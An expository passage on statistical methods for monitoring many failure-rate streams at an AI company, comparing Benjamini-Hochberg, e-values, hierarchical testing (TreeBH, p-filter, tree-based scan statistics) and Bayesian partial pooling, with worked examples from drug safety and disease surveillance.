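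In theory, negative correlations can push the FDR well above its limit. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, constructed cases in which the unaffected streams rise together while the failing ones fall. The FDR is then about 15% with a limit of 10%, and about 8% with a limit of 5%. These cases need a very large number of tests in a contrived arrangement, but smaller excesses can occur with far fewer. In *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence*, Lyu and Wang (2026) found an arrangement of eight tests, two of them with real effects, that raises the FDR from 10% to 10.5%.

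A company needs two-sided tests if it also wants to detect drops in failure rates, which could mean that a grader has stopped working. For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that BH kept the FDR within its limit for two-sided tests of normally distributed statistics, whatever their correlations. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with a counterexample that GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. The FDR in that example is above 1.04%, where the limit is 1%. Lei later constructed examples with an FDR of about 12%, where the limit is 10%.

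With no assumption at all about dependence, the bound is much weaker. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that the FDR can then be larger by a factor of up to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m,

which is about 7.5 for 1,000 tests. A nominal 10% could in principle be 75%. Their correction runs BH with q divided by this factor, which restores the guarantee under any dependence.

In the running example, this protection isn't worth the detections it loses. A lone stream needs 27 failures to be flagged, two more than under Bonferroni. When 20 streams double, the corrected procedure catches about 14% of them, while Bonferroni catches 16% and has a stronger guarantee. The corrected procedure overtakes Bonferroni only when roughly 30 streams double at once. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) and *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) improve on the correction while keeping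 its guarantee, but for failures on this scale Bonferroni is the simpler choice. If the company's only worry is moderate negative correlation, ordinary BH with a somewhat lower q is more sensible, though it has no formal guarantee in that case.

### E-values

Another way to handle unknown dependence is to replace p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. You can think of it as the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If nothing is wrong, the bet makes no profit on average, so a payout of $1,000 is strong evidence of a failure.

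For a stream that averages 10 failures a day, one possible e-value compares how likely the count x is under a doubled rate with how likely it is under the normal rate:

e = 2ˣ × e⁻¹⁰ (where the e on the right is the mathematical constant 2.718…).

A count of 10 gives about 0.05, and a count of 25 gives about 1,500.

The e-BH rule, which Wang and Ramdas (2020) introduced in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kq), and raises alarms on the first k streams. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives a short proof that the rule keeps the FDR at or below q. If the rule raises R alarms, every flagged stream has an e-value of at least m/(Rq), so 1/R is at most q/m times that e-value. Each unaffected stream therefore adds at most q/m times its e-value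 to the share of alarms that are false. Its expected e-value is at most 1, so it adds at most q/m on average, and all the unaffected streams together add at most q. The proof holds under any dependence between streams because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

The rule loses a lot of power on a single day's counts. With the e-value above, a lone stream needs 28 failures to be flagged, and when failures double in 20 streams, e-BH catches about 9% of them. Other e-values would give somewhat different figures. Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that p-values often have more power when the statistical model is right, and recommend e-values when the model is doubtful or the dependence is complicated. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar loss when AI agents searched for patterns in other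 models' behaviour. Adding e-BH removed 36% of the true discoveries on average. The stronger reason to use e-values in monitoring is that evidence can build up over many days, which a one-day comparison doesn't measure.

### An average over many days

The FDR is an expected value, and the actual share of false alarms on a given day can be far above it. Benjamini and Hochberg would have preferred to limit the actual share, but no rule that ever raises an alarm can do this, because a single alarm makes the share 100% when nothing is wrong. BH can only make such days rare. In the running example, it raises a false alarm on about 5% of days when nothing is wrong, half of the permitted 10%, because the count has to be a whole number.

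The FDR is an average in which days without alarms count as zero. A company with few failures has many such days, so far more than 10% of its alarms can be false even when the FDR is limited to 10%. Suppose again that one stream doubles for a single day about once every ten days. BH catches one of these failures about every 60 days and raises a false alarm about every 15 days. Over a year, about four-fifths of its alarms are false, even though the FDR is below 10% every day. This is slightly worse than strict correction, where three-quarters were false. Nine out of ten alarms will be real only if most alarms come from days with many real failures.

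Correlation makes the false share vary even more. In Dobriban's counterexample, one hidden factor affects every test. The average false share is about 1%, but the bounds in his proof imply that at least 38% of the discoveries are false when the factor is three to four standard deviations above its mean, which happens about once in 760 repetitions. A company whose graders all depend on the same underlying model could similarly get a long list of mostly false alarms after a bad update, even though its long-run average false share remains low.

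### Alarms that make room for others

Since every true alarm loosens the cut-off, a large failure in one place leads to more false alarms everywhere else. Lyu and Wang describe two opposing effects of true alarms, which lower the share of alarms that are false but also let more false ones through. Suppose an update breaks half of the 100 Spanish streams so badly that all 50 are certain to raise alarms. The cut-off for every stream falls to 20 failures. The company now gets about 3.3 false alarms a day instead of the usual 0.06, but these are still only about 6% of all its alarms.

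However, the list's 94% reliability doesn't apply to the alarms seen by the engineer who handles Korean. The looser cut-off produces a false Korean alarm on about 29% of days, and if nothing is wrong in Korean, every alarm this engineer sees is false. The looser cut-off would also catch a doubled Korean stream on 53% of days instead of 17%. But the evidence about Korean hasn't changed, and it seems odd that a failure in Spanish should decide how much evidence the engineer needs.

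This matters most when a known failure takes weeks to fix. As long as the broken streams stay in the family, they loosen the cut-off for all the others every day. The company can avoid this by removing them from the calculation until the repair is done.

The company could also run BH separately for each language. A stream flagged on its own would then need only 22 failures, which a stream whose failure rate has doubled reaches on 36% of days, and the 10% limit would apply to each engineer's list. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that a limit that holds in each family of tests also holds for all of them together, provided the families are large and each includes at least one false null hypothesis. On most days a monitoring company will not meet that condition. When nothing is wrong anywhere, each language has about a 7% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one across all ten languages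 is about 50%.

E-values offer a more flexible solution. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the FDR guarantee still holds for any S hypotheses someone picks, provided their e-values are all larger than m/(Sq), and there is no such result for p-values. The Korean engineer could therefore choose two alarms from the full list and keep the 10% limit for that choice, as long as both e-values were above 5,000. In the running example, reaching that threshold takes 27 failures in each stream.

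## The case for testing along a hierarchy

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) treats the 1,000 streams of the running example as one flat list, although they form a tree. All harms divide into 20 categories, each category into 10 languages, and each language into 5 products. A company testing along this hierarchy starts with the large branches, and tests the smaller branches inside a large branch only if that branch shows a problem.

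People who investigate failures already think at several levels. A policy team asks whether harassment has got worse anywhere, its Korean specialists ask about harassment in Korean, and the engineer on call needs to know which product to look at. Testing along a hierarchy also requires fewer tests, because investigators can skip the smaller branches within any branch where the test found nothing. Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Testing hypotheses on a tree*, proposed a procedure called TreeBH that gives an error guarantee at each level. It also lets investigators put off collecting data on a small branch until the test of the larger one has found something. For example, a company could run its graders on everything and pay human reviewers only for the categories that the tests flag.

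### Why a reliable list of streams can give unreliable categories

When BH limits the false discovery rate (FDR) for a list of streams, the limit does not apply to categories later assembled from that list. Suppose an update breaks all 50 harassment streams as badly as the 50 Spanish ones in the earlier example. Flat BH again raises about 3.3 false alarms, or 6% of all alarms. On an average day, these fall in about three of the other 19 categories, so a manager who asks which categories have a problem will be given about four, of which only harassment has one.

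Barber and Ramdas (2015), in *The p-filter*, simulated 1,000 hypotheses in 100 groups, with all 55 real effects in ten of the groups. BH kept the FDR for single hypotheses within its limit, but it selected many groups with no real effects.

### How TreeBH works

TreeBH needs a p-value for each category as well as for each stream. Bogomolov and colleagues mostly build these from the bottom up with a formula known as Simes' method. If a category has k streams, and p₍₁₎ ≤ p₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₖ₎ are their p-values in order, the category's Simes p-value is

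p = the smallest value of p₍ⱼ₎ × k/j, for j from 1 to k.

The category's p-value tests the null hypothesis that nothing is wrong in any of the category's streams. It equals the lowest FDR limit at which BH, run on that category alone, would raise at least one alarm. If the tree has more levels, the company applies the same formula to the category p-values and repeats this at each level up to the top.

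TreeBH then tests from the top down. It applies BH to the category p-values at the chosen level q, and tests streams only within the categories it selects. In each of those categories, it applies BH at a stricter level, q multiplied by the share of categories selected. If the hierarchy has more layers, it multiplies by the share selected at each step on the way down.

Here is an invented example with four categories of five streams each and q = 0.10.

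| Category | p-values of its streams | Simes p-value | BH threshold | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.025 | yes |
| Hate | 0.011, 0.25, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.055 | 0.050 | no |
| Sexual content | 0.06, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.075 | no |
| Self-harm | 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.65, 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.100 | no |

TreeBH selects one category in four, so it tests the harassment streams at 0.10 × 1/4 = 0.025. The BH thresholds for the three smallest p-values are then 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015. All three p-values meet their thresholds, so the company gets three alarms. Flat BH on all 20 streams would raise a fourth, on the hate stream with a p-value of 0.011, because the harassment alarms loosen its threshold.

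The stricter level inside a category corrects for how the category was chosen. TreeBH tests the streams in harassment because some of the category's p-values are small, which can happen by chance. If nothing is wrong anywhere, the top-level test is enough to control false alarms, since a stream can't be flagged unless its category is flagged first. But a category with a real failure can contain many healthy streams, as *Detecting Where Effects Occur by Testing Hypotheses in Order* (2026) points out for trees in general, and once the category is correctly flagged, the top-level test no longer protects those streams from false alarms.

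In the running example, TreeBH catches a lone doubled stream on 17% of days, just as flat BH does. The category's Simes p-value is 50 times the stream's p-value and must be at most 0.10/20 = 0.005, so the stream's p-value must be at most 0.0001. That is the same threshold as under flat BH, and reaching it again takes 25 failures. Adding languages as a middle level doesn't change the threshold, because 20 × 10 × 5 is still 1,000.

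The two procedures differ when failures are concentrated in one category. If harassment breaks in all 50 streams, a stream in another category needs 24 failures to be flagged under TreeBH, compared with 20 under flat BH. TreeBH reduces false alarms outside harassment from 3.3 a day to about one a week. But it also misses more real failures, catching a stream in another category whose failure rate has doubled on only 23% of days, compared with 53% under flat BH. The stricter rule still seems easier to defend, since flat BH loosens the cut-off for the other categories without any new evidence about them.

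### The error rate that TreeBH controls

TreeBH limits the average share of false alarms within the selected categories. With two levels, this is

E[(1/S) × (FDP₁ + FDP₂ + … + FDPₛ)],

where S is the number of selected categories and FDPᵢ is the share of false alarms among all alarms in the i-th of them. The average counts as zero if no category is selected. Each selected category has the same weight, whether it has one alarm or fifty. A false alarm that is alone in its category therefore counts as a 100% error there, while in the ordinary FDR it would almost vanish among fifty true alarms elsewhere. With more levels, a family of streams gets less weight the more branches TreeBH selected on the way down to it.

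This suits a company where a separate team handles each category, because it limits the share of false discoveries that a team sees on average. A central team that reads the whole list might prefer the procedures in Lynch and Guo's (2016) *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses*, which limit the share of false discoveries across the whole tree, counting categories and streams together.

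Bogomolov and colleagues prove their guarantee for streams with the same positive dependence that BH requires, if the company uses Simes p-values and the same q at every level. They also give a version for arbitrary dependence, which in the running example would divide q by about 7.5 when testing streams, the same correction as for flat BH and with the same loss of power.

Bogomolov and colleagues tried TreeBH on 496 types of gut bacteria from 86 tumour samples and 91 normal ones, arranged in the usual taxonomic tree. TreeBH found 19 types that differed between the two groups, while flat BH found 33. Of the 11 species that only BH found, 10 were not fully classified. TreeBH found four species that BH had missed, including two from a group already linked to colorectal cancer. Bogomolov and colleagues consider the TreeBH results easier to interpret. The results are weak evidence that TreeBH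 is more accurate, because nobody knows which of the differences are real, and a poorly classified bacterium can still be associated with cancer.

### Totals and single streams

Simes p-values cannot add up weak evidence across streams. Suppose harassment failures rise by 20% in all 50 of the category's streams, from an average of 10 a day to 12 in each. Almost no stream reaches 25, and TreeBH selects the category on about 4% of days. Yet the category's total rises from 500 to 600, an increase of about 4.5 standard deviations. TreeBH accepts any valid p-value for a category, so the company could calculate one from the total. The category would then pass at about 560 failures, and TreeBH would select it on 95% of days.

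Totals have the opposite weakness, since a doubled stream raises its category's total only from 500 to 510. The total then reaches 560 on 1.5% of days, compared with 0.5% when nothing is wrong. On the other days, TreeBH does not test the stream. The table shows how often each kind of p-value leads TreeBH to select the category.

| What happens in the category | Simes p-value | Total |
|---|---|---|
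| One stream doubles | 17% | 1.5% |
| One stream triples | 85% | 4% |
| Ten streams double | 87% | 95% |
| All 50 streams rise by 20% | 4% | 95% |

The second row shows the most serious problem for a top-down method. A tripled failure rate is obvious to anyone who looks at the stream, but a company that tests totals first would look on only one day in 25. The rate in a single stream would have to rise about sevenfold before the category total passed the first test half the time. Testing totals first therefore defeats the purpose of splitting the traffic, which is to catch failures confined to one stream.

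Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in a total, as Li, Hu and Satten (2019) note in *A Bottom-up Approach to Testing Hypotheses*. If a grader stops working in Japanese while harassment rises in Korean, the total may not change.

The company can largely avoid the choice by calculating both p-values for each category and using twice the smaller one, which is valid by the union bound. A lone stream still needs only 25 failures, because its p-value of 0.000047 is just below the new threshold of 0.00005. TreeBH also still selects a category with a 20% rise throughout on about 93% of days. Sometimes a category will now pass even though none of its streams does. For example, the engineer may learn that harassment is up but no segment stands out, which accurately describes a small general rise.

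Li and colleagues' method instead works from the bottom of the tree up, testing the smallest branches first. For each larger branch, it combines the p-values of the smaller branches it has not already flagged and tests whether they show any further effect. Weak signals can therefore add up even if no single stream raised an alarm. A category alarm is also more specific than under TreeBH, where it means that at least one stream is failing, though a reader could easily think the whole category has got worse. In the bottom-up method, one bad Korean stream cannot cause a category alarm, because the method sets that stream aside before testing the category.

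Strict correction can use the tree as well. *Detecting Where Effects Occur by Testing Hypotheses in Order* mentions a method by Meinshausen (2008), which gives each branch a share of the error limit in proportion to its size. With a 5% limit, a category is tested at 0.05 × 50/1,000 = 0.0025 and a stream at 0.00005. The stream's level is the same as under Bonferroni, so adding the category tests doesn't make it stricter. The familywise error rate (FWER) stays within 5% because the first false alarm on any path down the tree must come from one of the largest branches in which nothing is wrong. Those branches don't overlap, so their shares add up to at most 5%. The method still tests a stream only if its category has passed, so a company that used totals would again miss most localized failures.

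### The tree-based scan statistic

Drug safety researchers have the same problem with side effects. A drug may cause one specific illness, such as a paralysed bowel, or a range of digestive diseases that are each too rare to notice. Researchers often use the tree-based scan statistic, which tests all branches at once, so a small branch can be tested without a larger one passing first. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues introduced it in 2003 to study deaths from occupational disease. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of the method, of which 16 applied it to vaccines and 10 to drugs.

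The method scores each branch by a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two explanations fit the data. One is that the branch has a higher failure rate than the rest of the tree, and the other is that the rates are in their usual proportions. Let C be the number of failures in the whole tree, c the number in the branch, and E the number expected there if the C failures followed the usual proportions. When c is greater than E, the logarithm of the ratio is

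LLR = c ln(c/E) + (C − c) ln((C − c)/(C − E)),

and otherwise the score is zero.

The test statistic is the largest score of any branch. To find out how large it would be by chance, the analyst distributes the C failures at random over the tree in the usual proportions, scores all the branches again and records the largest score. Park, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeat this 9,999 times in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection*. If the real data's largest score ranks R-th among all 10,000, the p-value is R/10,000. Every simulated dataset goes through the same search as the real one, so the comparison accounts for the number of branches and their overlap. The maxT method corrects for correlated streams by the same logic.

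In the running example, a stream with 25 failures scores 7.9, and a category with 600 scores 8.9. A stream with 20 failures scores 3.9, while its category, with 510, scores only 0.1. If the tree consists of the 1,000 streams and the 20 categories and the company limits the FWER to 5%, the scan flags a lone stream at 25 failures and a category at about 595. It can thus find both a large increase in one stream and a small increase across a category. But a Bonferroni correction over the same 1,020 tests is slightly more sensitive, with cut-offs of 25 and about 590. Simulation is more useful when a company searches many overlapping branches or time periods, because the Bonferroni correction is then too cautious.

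New York City's health department has used the scan on disease surveillance data, which resemble a stream of graded failures more closely than drug trial data do. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* (Greene, Latash and colleagues, 2025) describes how the department searched the family tree of coronavirus variants every week for branches whose share of cases had recently grown. On 22 June 2023, it searched 200 branches over periods of 14 to 28 days, which took a little over four minutes, and six branches stood out. One was the variant EG.5.1, with 11 cases where 2.5 were expected. Chance alone should produce a result that unusual about once in 35 years of weekly searches. Seven weeks after the search, the World Health Organization named EG.5.1's parent, EG.5, a variant of interest.

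The department also searched for salmonella outbreaks for a year and found 17 clusters. Two were data errors, in which the laboratory had sequenced several samples from one patient. The other 15 were worth investigating, though seven remained unexplained. The department had set its alarm level so that chance would produce a cluster about every 100 days, so three or four of the 17 could have been due to chance. One cluster appeared only on a broad branch. Its seven cases fell into three more closely related subgroups, two of which belonged to outbreaks in several states. Greene and colleagues had no complete list of real outbreaks, so these figures are better evidence about false alarms than about missed outbreaks.

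Park and colleagues simulated reports on 500 drugs and 300 side effects and compared the scan with seven other methods, including the gamma-Poisson shrinker, a form of partial pooling. Only the scan kept its rate of false positives at the intended level, as expected, since the other methods were not designed to search several levels of a tree at once. No method was consistently best at finding real effects.

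The scan compares each branch with the rest of the tree, so it cannot detect a rise that affects every branch equally. If every stream's failure rate goes up by 20%, the proportions stay the same and no branch scores highly. The company would need a separate test of the overall total, which would rise from 10,000 to 12,000, or 20 standard deviations. The formula also assumes that a count of zero is due to chance. Park and Jung (2022), in *A tree-based scan statistic for zero-inflated count data*, show that the results can be biased if many of the zeros were inevitable. An AI company has such zeros too, because a product without a browser tool can never show calculator hacking.

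### Failures that cut across the tree

A tree splits on one attribute first, but a failure may follow an attribute lower down. Suppose failures in Spanish rise by 20% in every category. The Spanish total rises from 1,000 to 1,200, an increase of more than six standard deviations. But in a tree that splits by category first, no branch contains all the Spanish streams. Each category's total rises only from 500 to 510, so the failure is as hard to detect in these totals as a single doubled stream.

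Greene and colleagues describe the same weakness in salmonella surveillance. Outbreaks from pet reptiles or backyard poultry often involve several unrelated strains, so the cases are spread over distant branches and the scan can miss them. Their results also depended on the names in the tree. In October 2022 the scan detected a group of variants late because the naming system did not yet include them, although they had been in the city for more than a month. A new kind of AI failure would also lack its own branch, so its cases would be divided among existing categories or left out.

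Evidence on whether a natural-looking tree helps is discouraging. In *Incorporating Phylogenetic Information in Microbiome Differential Abundance Studies*, Bichat, Plassais and colleagues (2020) tested methods that use the evolutionary tree of bacteria to find those that differ between two groups. They found that the evolutionary tree did no better than one built from correlations in the data, and sometimes did worse, and concluded that evolutionary information had no effect on detection power or FDR control. Their methods smooth p-values over the tree, unlike TreeBH, but the result is a reason not to assume that failures follow a company's own list of categories.

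A severe failure that affects every category causes a different problem. Suppose an update breaks Spanish in one product, so that 20 streams, one in each category, are certain to raise alarms. TreeBH then selects all 20 categories and tests the streams in each at the full 10% level. Every other stream needs only 20 failures to raise an alarm, which produces about 3.4 false alarms a day. These make up 14% of the whole list of alarms, even though the average false share within a category is 8% and so TreeBH's guarantee holds.

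With the p-filter of Barber and Ramdas, the company doesn't have to choose one tree. It lists all the groupings it cares about, which may overlap, in this case single streams, categories, languages and products. It then calculates a Simes p-value for every group. A stream raises an alarm only if its own p-value and those of its category, language and product all meet the thresholds for their groupings.

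The algorithm starts with each threshold t equal to the FDR limit for that grouping. If a grouping has G groups, at most about G × t of them should pass the threshold by chance. Dividing G × t by the number of groups that contain an alarm therefore gives a conservative estimate of the share of those groups that are false discoveries. If the estimate is above the limit, the algorithm lowers t. This can remove alarms and so raise the estimates for other groupings, so the algorithm rechecks every grouping until no threshold changes. Under positive dependence, the FDR is then within its limit for streams, categories, languages and products at the same time.

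When only one stream is failing, it needs 25 failures here too. The table compares the three procedures, each with a 10% limit, on the day Spanish breaks in one product.

| Procedure | Failures needed in other streams | False alarms a day | Doubled Korean stream caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat BH | 21 | 1.6 | 44% |
| TreeBH, categories first | 20 | 3.4 | 53% |
| p-filter | 24 | about 0.15 | 22% |

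With the p-filter, the Spanish failure has little effect on the Korean team, because a Korean alarm also requires evidence of a problem in Korean. A version of TreeBH that tested languages first would also have protected the team, but the company would have had to know in advance that the next big failure would be specific to one language.

The p-filter never raises more alarms than flat BH at the same limit for streams, because each added grouping is another condition a stream must meet. In a simulation with a grid of 10,000 hypotheses, Barber and Ramdas placed most of the real effects in two square blocks and scattered 15 others so that each was alone in its row and column. The p-filter kept false rows and columns to a minimum, but BH was much better at finding the 15 scattered effects, which correspond to localized failures. Speed is not a concern with 1,000 streams, but Bogomolov and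 colleagues found the p-filter slow and left it out of a genetic simulation with about 11 million hypotheses because it would have run for more than a day.

Since the p-filter relies on Simes p-values, it would still miss the 20% rise in Spanish. Testing the totals directly is the simplest way to catch it. The 20 categories, 10 languages and 5 products add only 35 tests to the 1,000 that the company already runs. Under Bonferroni at 5%, a lone stream still needs 25 failures to raise an alarm, and the Spanish total raises one on about 98% of days. In this example, most of the benefit of a hierarchy comes from testing the totals as well as the streams, and the company can do that without requiring a category to pass before testing its streams.

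## The case for estimating rates instead of correcting tests

Strict correction, false discovery rate (FDR) control and hierarchical testing all require more evidence from a stream because the company is testing many others. Some statisticians reject that requirement, for different reasons. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argued for leaving p-values uncorrected. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argued for estimating all the effects together in one model, which usually makes a separate correction unnecessary.

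### Leaving the tests uncorrected

*Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) describes Rothman's paper as the clearest objection to correction. Rothman argued that correction reduces false positives but increases misses, as it does in the running example. He also argued that routine correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever a researcher observes, whereas empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws. In his view, people who study real observations, not random numbers, should therefore make fewer errors of interpretation if they don't correct. He added that scientists shouldn't be so afraid of false leads that they miss important findings.

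Frane replies that the Bonferroni correction doesn't assume the universal null hypothesis. The proof by the union bound shows that the correction limits the familywise error rate (FWER) even if only some of the null hypotheses are true. So a company can believe that something is always wrong somewhere and still want the correction.

Rothman's argument also suits monitoring less well than epidemiology. A company tests all 1,000 streams every day whether or not it suspects a problem, and on most days most of them haven't changed, so their counts vary mostly by chance. Without correction, the company gets about seven false alarms a day, which is acceptable only if following up each one takes little effort.

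Drug regulators have also not settled whether to correct tests for side effects for multiple testing. *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials* (Haguinet, Tibaldi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a European Medicines Agency document treats these tests as a way to flag possible side effects and considers correction counterproductive. An international guideline, ICH E9, considers correction useful for such tests, even though it treats missed side effects as a greater concern than false alarms.

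### Pulling noisy estimates together

Gelman and colleagues observe that in social science an effect is almost never exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting an effect's sign or size wrong. Errors in size are common among alarms. When the strict rule catches a stream whose failure rate has doubled, the count averages 27, because only counts of 25 or more raise an alarm. An engineer who estimates the rate from that count will think failures are running at 2.7 times the normal rate instead of twice.

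They recommend a multilevel model, which treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the data. Each estimate then moves toward the average, and estimates from noisier data move further. A classical correction leaves the estimates unchanged and widens their intervals.

Suppose the estimates have a standard error of σ and the true effects vary with a standard deviation of τ. Partial pooling multiplies the z-score for a difference between two groups (the difference divided by its standard error) by

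1/√(1 + σ²/τ²).

If the groups hardly differ, τ is small and almost no comparison remains significant. If they differ greatly, the factor is close to 1 and the model gives nearly the same results as an uncorrected analysis.

Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with a study of coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test, in eight schools. The best-performing school had a raw gain of 28 points, which pooling reduced to 11. They then simulated 1,000 similar studies with small true differences between schools and compared every pair of schools. Uncorrected tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of the studies, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With the multilevel model, the figures were 5% and 89%.

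Pooling can also strengthen a finding. In a trial of support for premature babies at eight sites, the Bonferroni intervals for a subgroup defined by birth weight included zero at four sites, while none of the multilevel intervals came close to zero. The programme helped on average, which supported the estimate at every site. Pooling would similarly strengthen the evidence for a 20% rise in harassment across all 50 harassment streams.

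The simulations favoured the model because the true effects came from a normal distribution, as the model assumed. Localized failures follow a different pattern, in which nearly all streams are unchanged and a few are far from their usual levels. Gelman and colleagues accept that effects of exactly zero can make sense in genetics, and that classical corrections "may not be such a bad idea" when the null hypothesis is approximately true. When few or no streams have changed, monitoring data are more like genetics data than education data.

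Researchers still use the argument to justify skipping correction. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret scientific claims, did not correct for multiple tests because its models pooled data across participants and across the conclusions they read. But pooling protects only the effects that a model pools. For example, a company that pooled its customers but estimated each language separately would have no protection when it compared languages.

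### The gamma-Poisson model

The gamma-Poisson model is the simplest form of partial pooling for counts of failures. Let E be the number of failures expected in a stream, n the number observed, and λ the stream's true failure rate as a multiple of normal. Then n follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE. The model also needs a prior, a distribution for λ before anyone sees the count. A convenient choice is a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, which has mean a/b and variance a/b².

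Multiplying the prior by the probability of the count, and leaving out constants, gives

λᵃ⁻¹e^(−bλ) × λⁿe^(−Eλ) = λᵃ⁺ⁿ⁻¹e^(−(b + E)λ).

This is another gamma distribution, with shape a + n and rate b + E. It is the posterior distribution, which describes what the company should believe about λ after seeing the count. Its mean is the pooled estimate:

(a + n)/(b + E).

The prior therefore acts like extra data, adding *a* to the observed failure count and *b* to the expected count. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 10. A stream with 20 failures where 10 were expected gets an estimate of 30/20 = 1.5. A smaller stream with 4 failures where 0.5 were expected gets 14/10.5 = 1.33, although its raw ratio is 8. The raw ratio gets half the weight in the first estimate and about 5% in the second.

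Pooling can change the order in which engineers look at streams. Ranking by p-value would put the small stream first, at 0.0018 against 0.0035, but ranking by the pooled estimates puts the larger stream first.

The company estimates the prior from all its streams together, an approach called empirical Bayes. If no rate had changed, counts with a mean of 10 would also have a variance of 10. Any extra variance reflects real differences between streams. If the counts had a variance of 20, dividing the extra 10 by E² = 100 would give λ a variance of 0.1, the variance of a gamma distribution with shape and rate both equal to 10. In practice, analysts usually choose the prior's parameters to make the full set of counts most probable. The gamma-Poisson shrinker, which drug safety researchers use to look for side effects, does this with a mixture of two gamma distributions, so it can describe ordinary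 and unusual ratios separately.

### From estimates to alarms

Gelman (2017) sees no use for significance levels or the FWER and would estimate the quantities of interest directly. An engineer still has to decide which streams to investigate. One way is to rank them by their pooled estimates and work down the list until time runs out. Another is to use the posterior probability that a stream's rate is above some level. In the example above, the probability that the rate is above normal is 98% for the larger stream and 83% for the smaller one.

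Drug safety researchers often report a signal when the 5th percentile of the ratio's posterior distribution is above 2, which means the probability that the ratio exceeds 2 is more than 95%. The threshold of 2 is a convention. Park and colleagues note that GlaxoSmithKline uses 2 while AstraZeneca uses 1.8.

A posterior probability measures how likely a failure is to be real, which a p-value does not. To calculate it, the company needs to know how common failures are. Suppose every stream in the running example has either its normal rate or double that rate. A count of x is 2ˣ × e⁻¹⁰ times as likely if the rate has doubled, which is the same formula as for the e-value earlier. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds that the rate has doubled gives the posterior odds.

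| Streams doubled, out of 1,000 | Failures needed for a 50% probability | Failures needed for a 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 28 |
| 10 | 22 | 25 |
| 100 | 18 | 21 |

When failures are more common, a stream needs fewer of them to reach a 90% probability that its failure rate has doubled, much as with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH). If the assumed share is right, the rate has really doubled in at least nine in ten of the streams that reach 90%.

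The table also shows the limits of a single day's data. At the company where one stream's failure rate doubles for a day about once every ten days, only one stream in 10,000 has a doubled rate on an average day. A stream there needs 28 failures in a day before a real problem is a more likely explanation than chance. A stream whose rate has doubled reaches 28 on 5% of days.

Every stream in the running example has the same baseline, so pooling toward a single average ranks the streams in the same order as their p-values do and changes only the company's cutoff. Pooling is more useful when streams differ in size, or when related streams provide evidence about one another.

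### Borrowing from related streams

In 2004, Berry and Berry developed a model of this second kind for clinical trials, which record many types of adverse event. They grouped the events by body system, such as the heart or the skin. For each event, the model estimates θ, the difference in log-odds between treated patients and the control group. The code in R-bloggers' *My implementation of Berry and Berry's hierarchical Bayes algorithm for adverse events* shows that θ is exactly zero with prior probability π, meaning the drug has no effect on the event, and otherwise comes from a normal distribution.

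Each body system has its own π and its own normal distribution. The model has three levels, so evidence about one event affects the estimates for others in the same body system and, more weakly, in other systems. *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data* gives an example in which one event has a large difference and the others have much smaller ones, so the model shrinks the large difference toward zero. *Bayesian hierarchical modeling for detecting safety signals in clinical trials*, by Xia, Ma and Carlin, extends the model to Poisson rates, which makes it suitable for failure counts.

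A monitoring company could use the same model with failure categories in place of body systems. Suppose a harassment stream has 22 failures. The probability that its failure rate has doubled is 98% if the rate has doubled in a fifth of all harassment streams, but 16% if it has doubled in only one in 1,000. After a broad failure, BH makes every stream easier to flag, while this model does so mainly for streams in the affected category.

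Like TreeBH, a model grouped by category would have trouble with a failure that affects Spanish in every category. To handle this, the company could add a second set of effects for languages. Gelman and colleagues advise against treating combinations of several attributes as one set of interchangeable groups. They admit that models for complicated structures need more research, but add that classical corrections also treat all comparisons alike.

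Very small streams are hard for any method to handle. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events*, a review, found that two error-controlling procedures discard extremely rare events before the analysis begins. One four-level Bayesian model instead merges rare events into larger groups. Merging is better for a company worried about failures in small segments, because a discarded stream can never trigger an alarm.

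### The comparison on health-plan data

*Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* (Brown, Petronis and colleagues, 2013) applied the gamma-Poisson shrinker and the tree-based scan statistic to the same records, which covered about 3.4 million members of nine American health plans from 1999 to 2003. For two antifungal and two diabetes drugs, the study compared the number of new diagnoses on days when patients were taking the drug with the number expected from days without it, adjusted for age, sex and health plan. It sorted 1,676 diagnosis codes into 183 overlapping groups on four levels of a tree.

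The scan corrected its p-values for the search over the whole tree. The shrinker analysed each level separately and gave a signal if the lower end of the 95% interval for the ratio was at least 1.5. The scan found 71 signals, including all 48 that the shrinker found.

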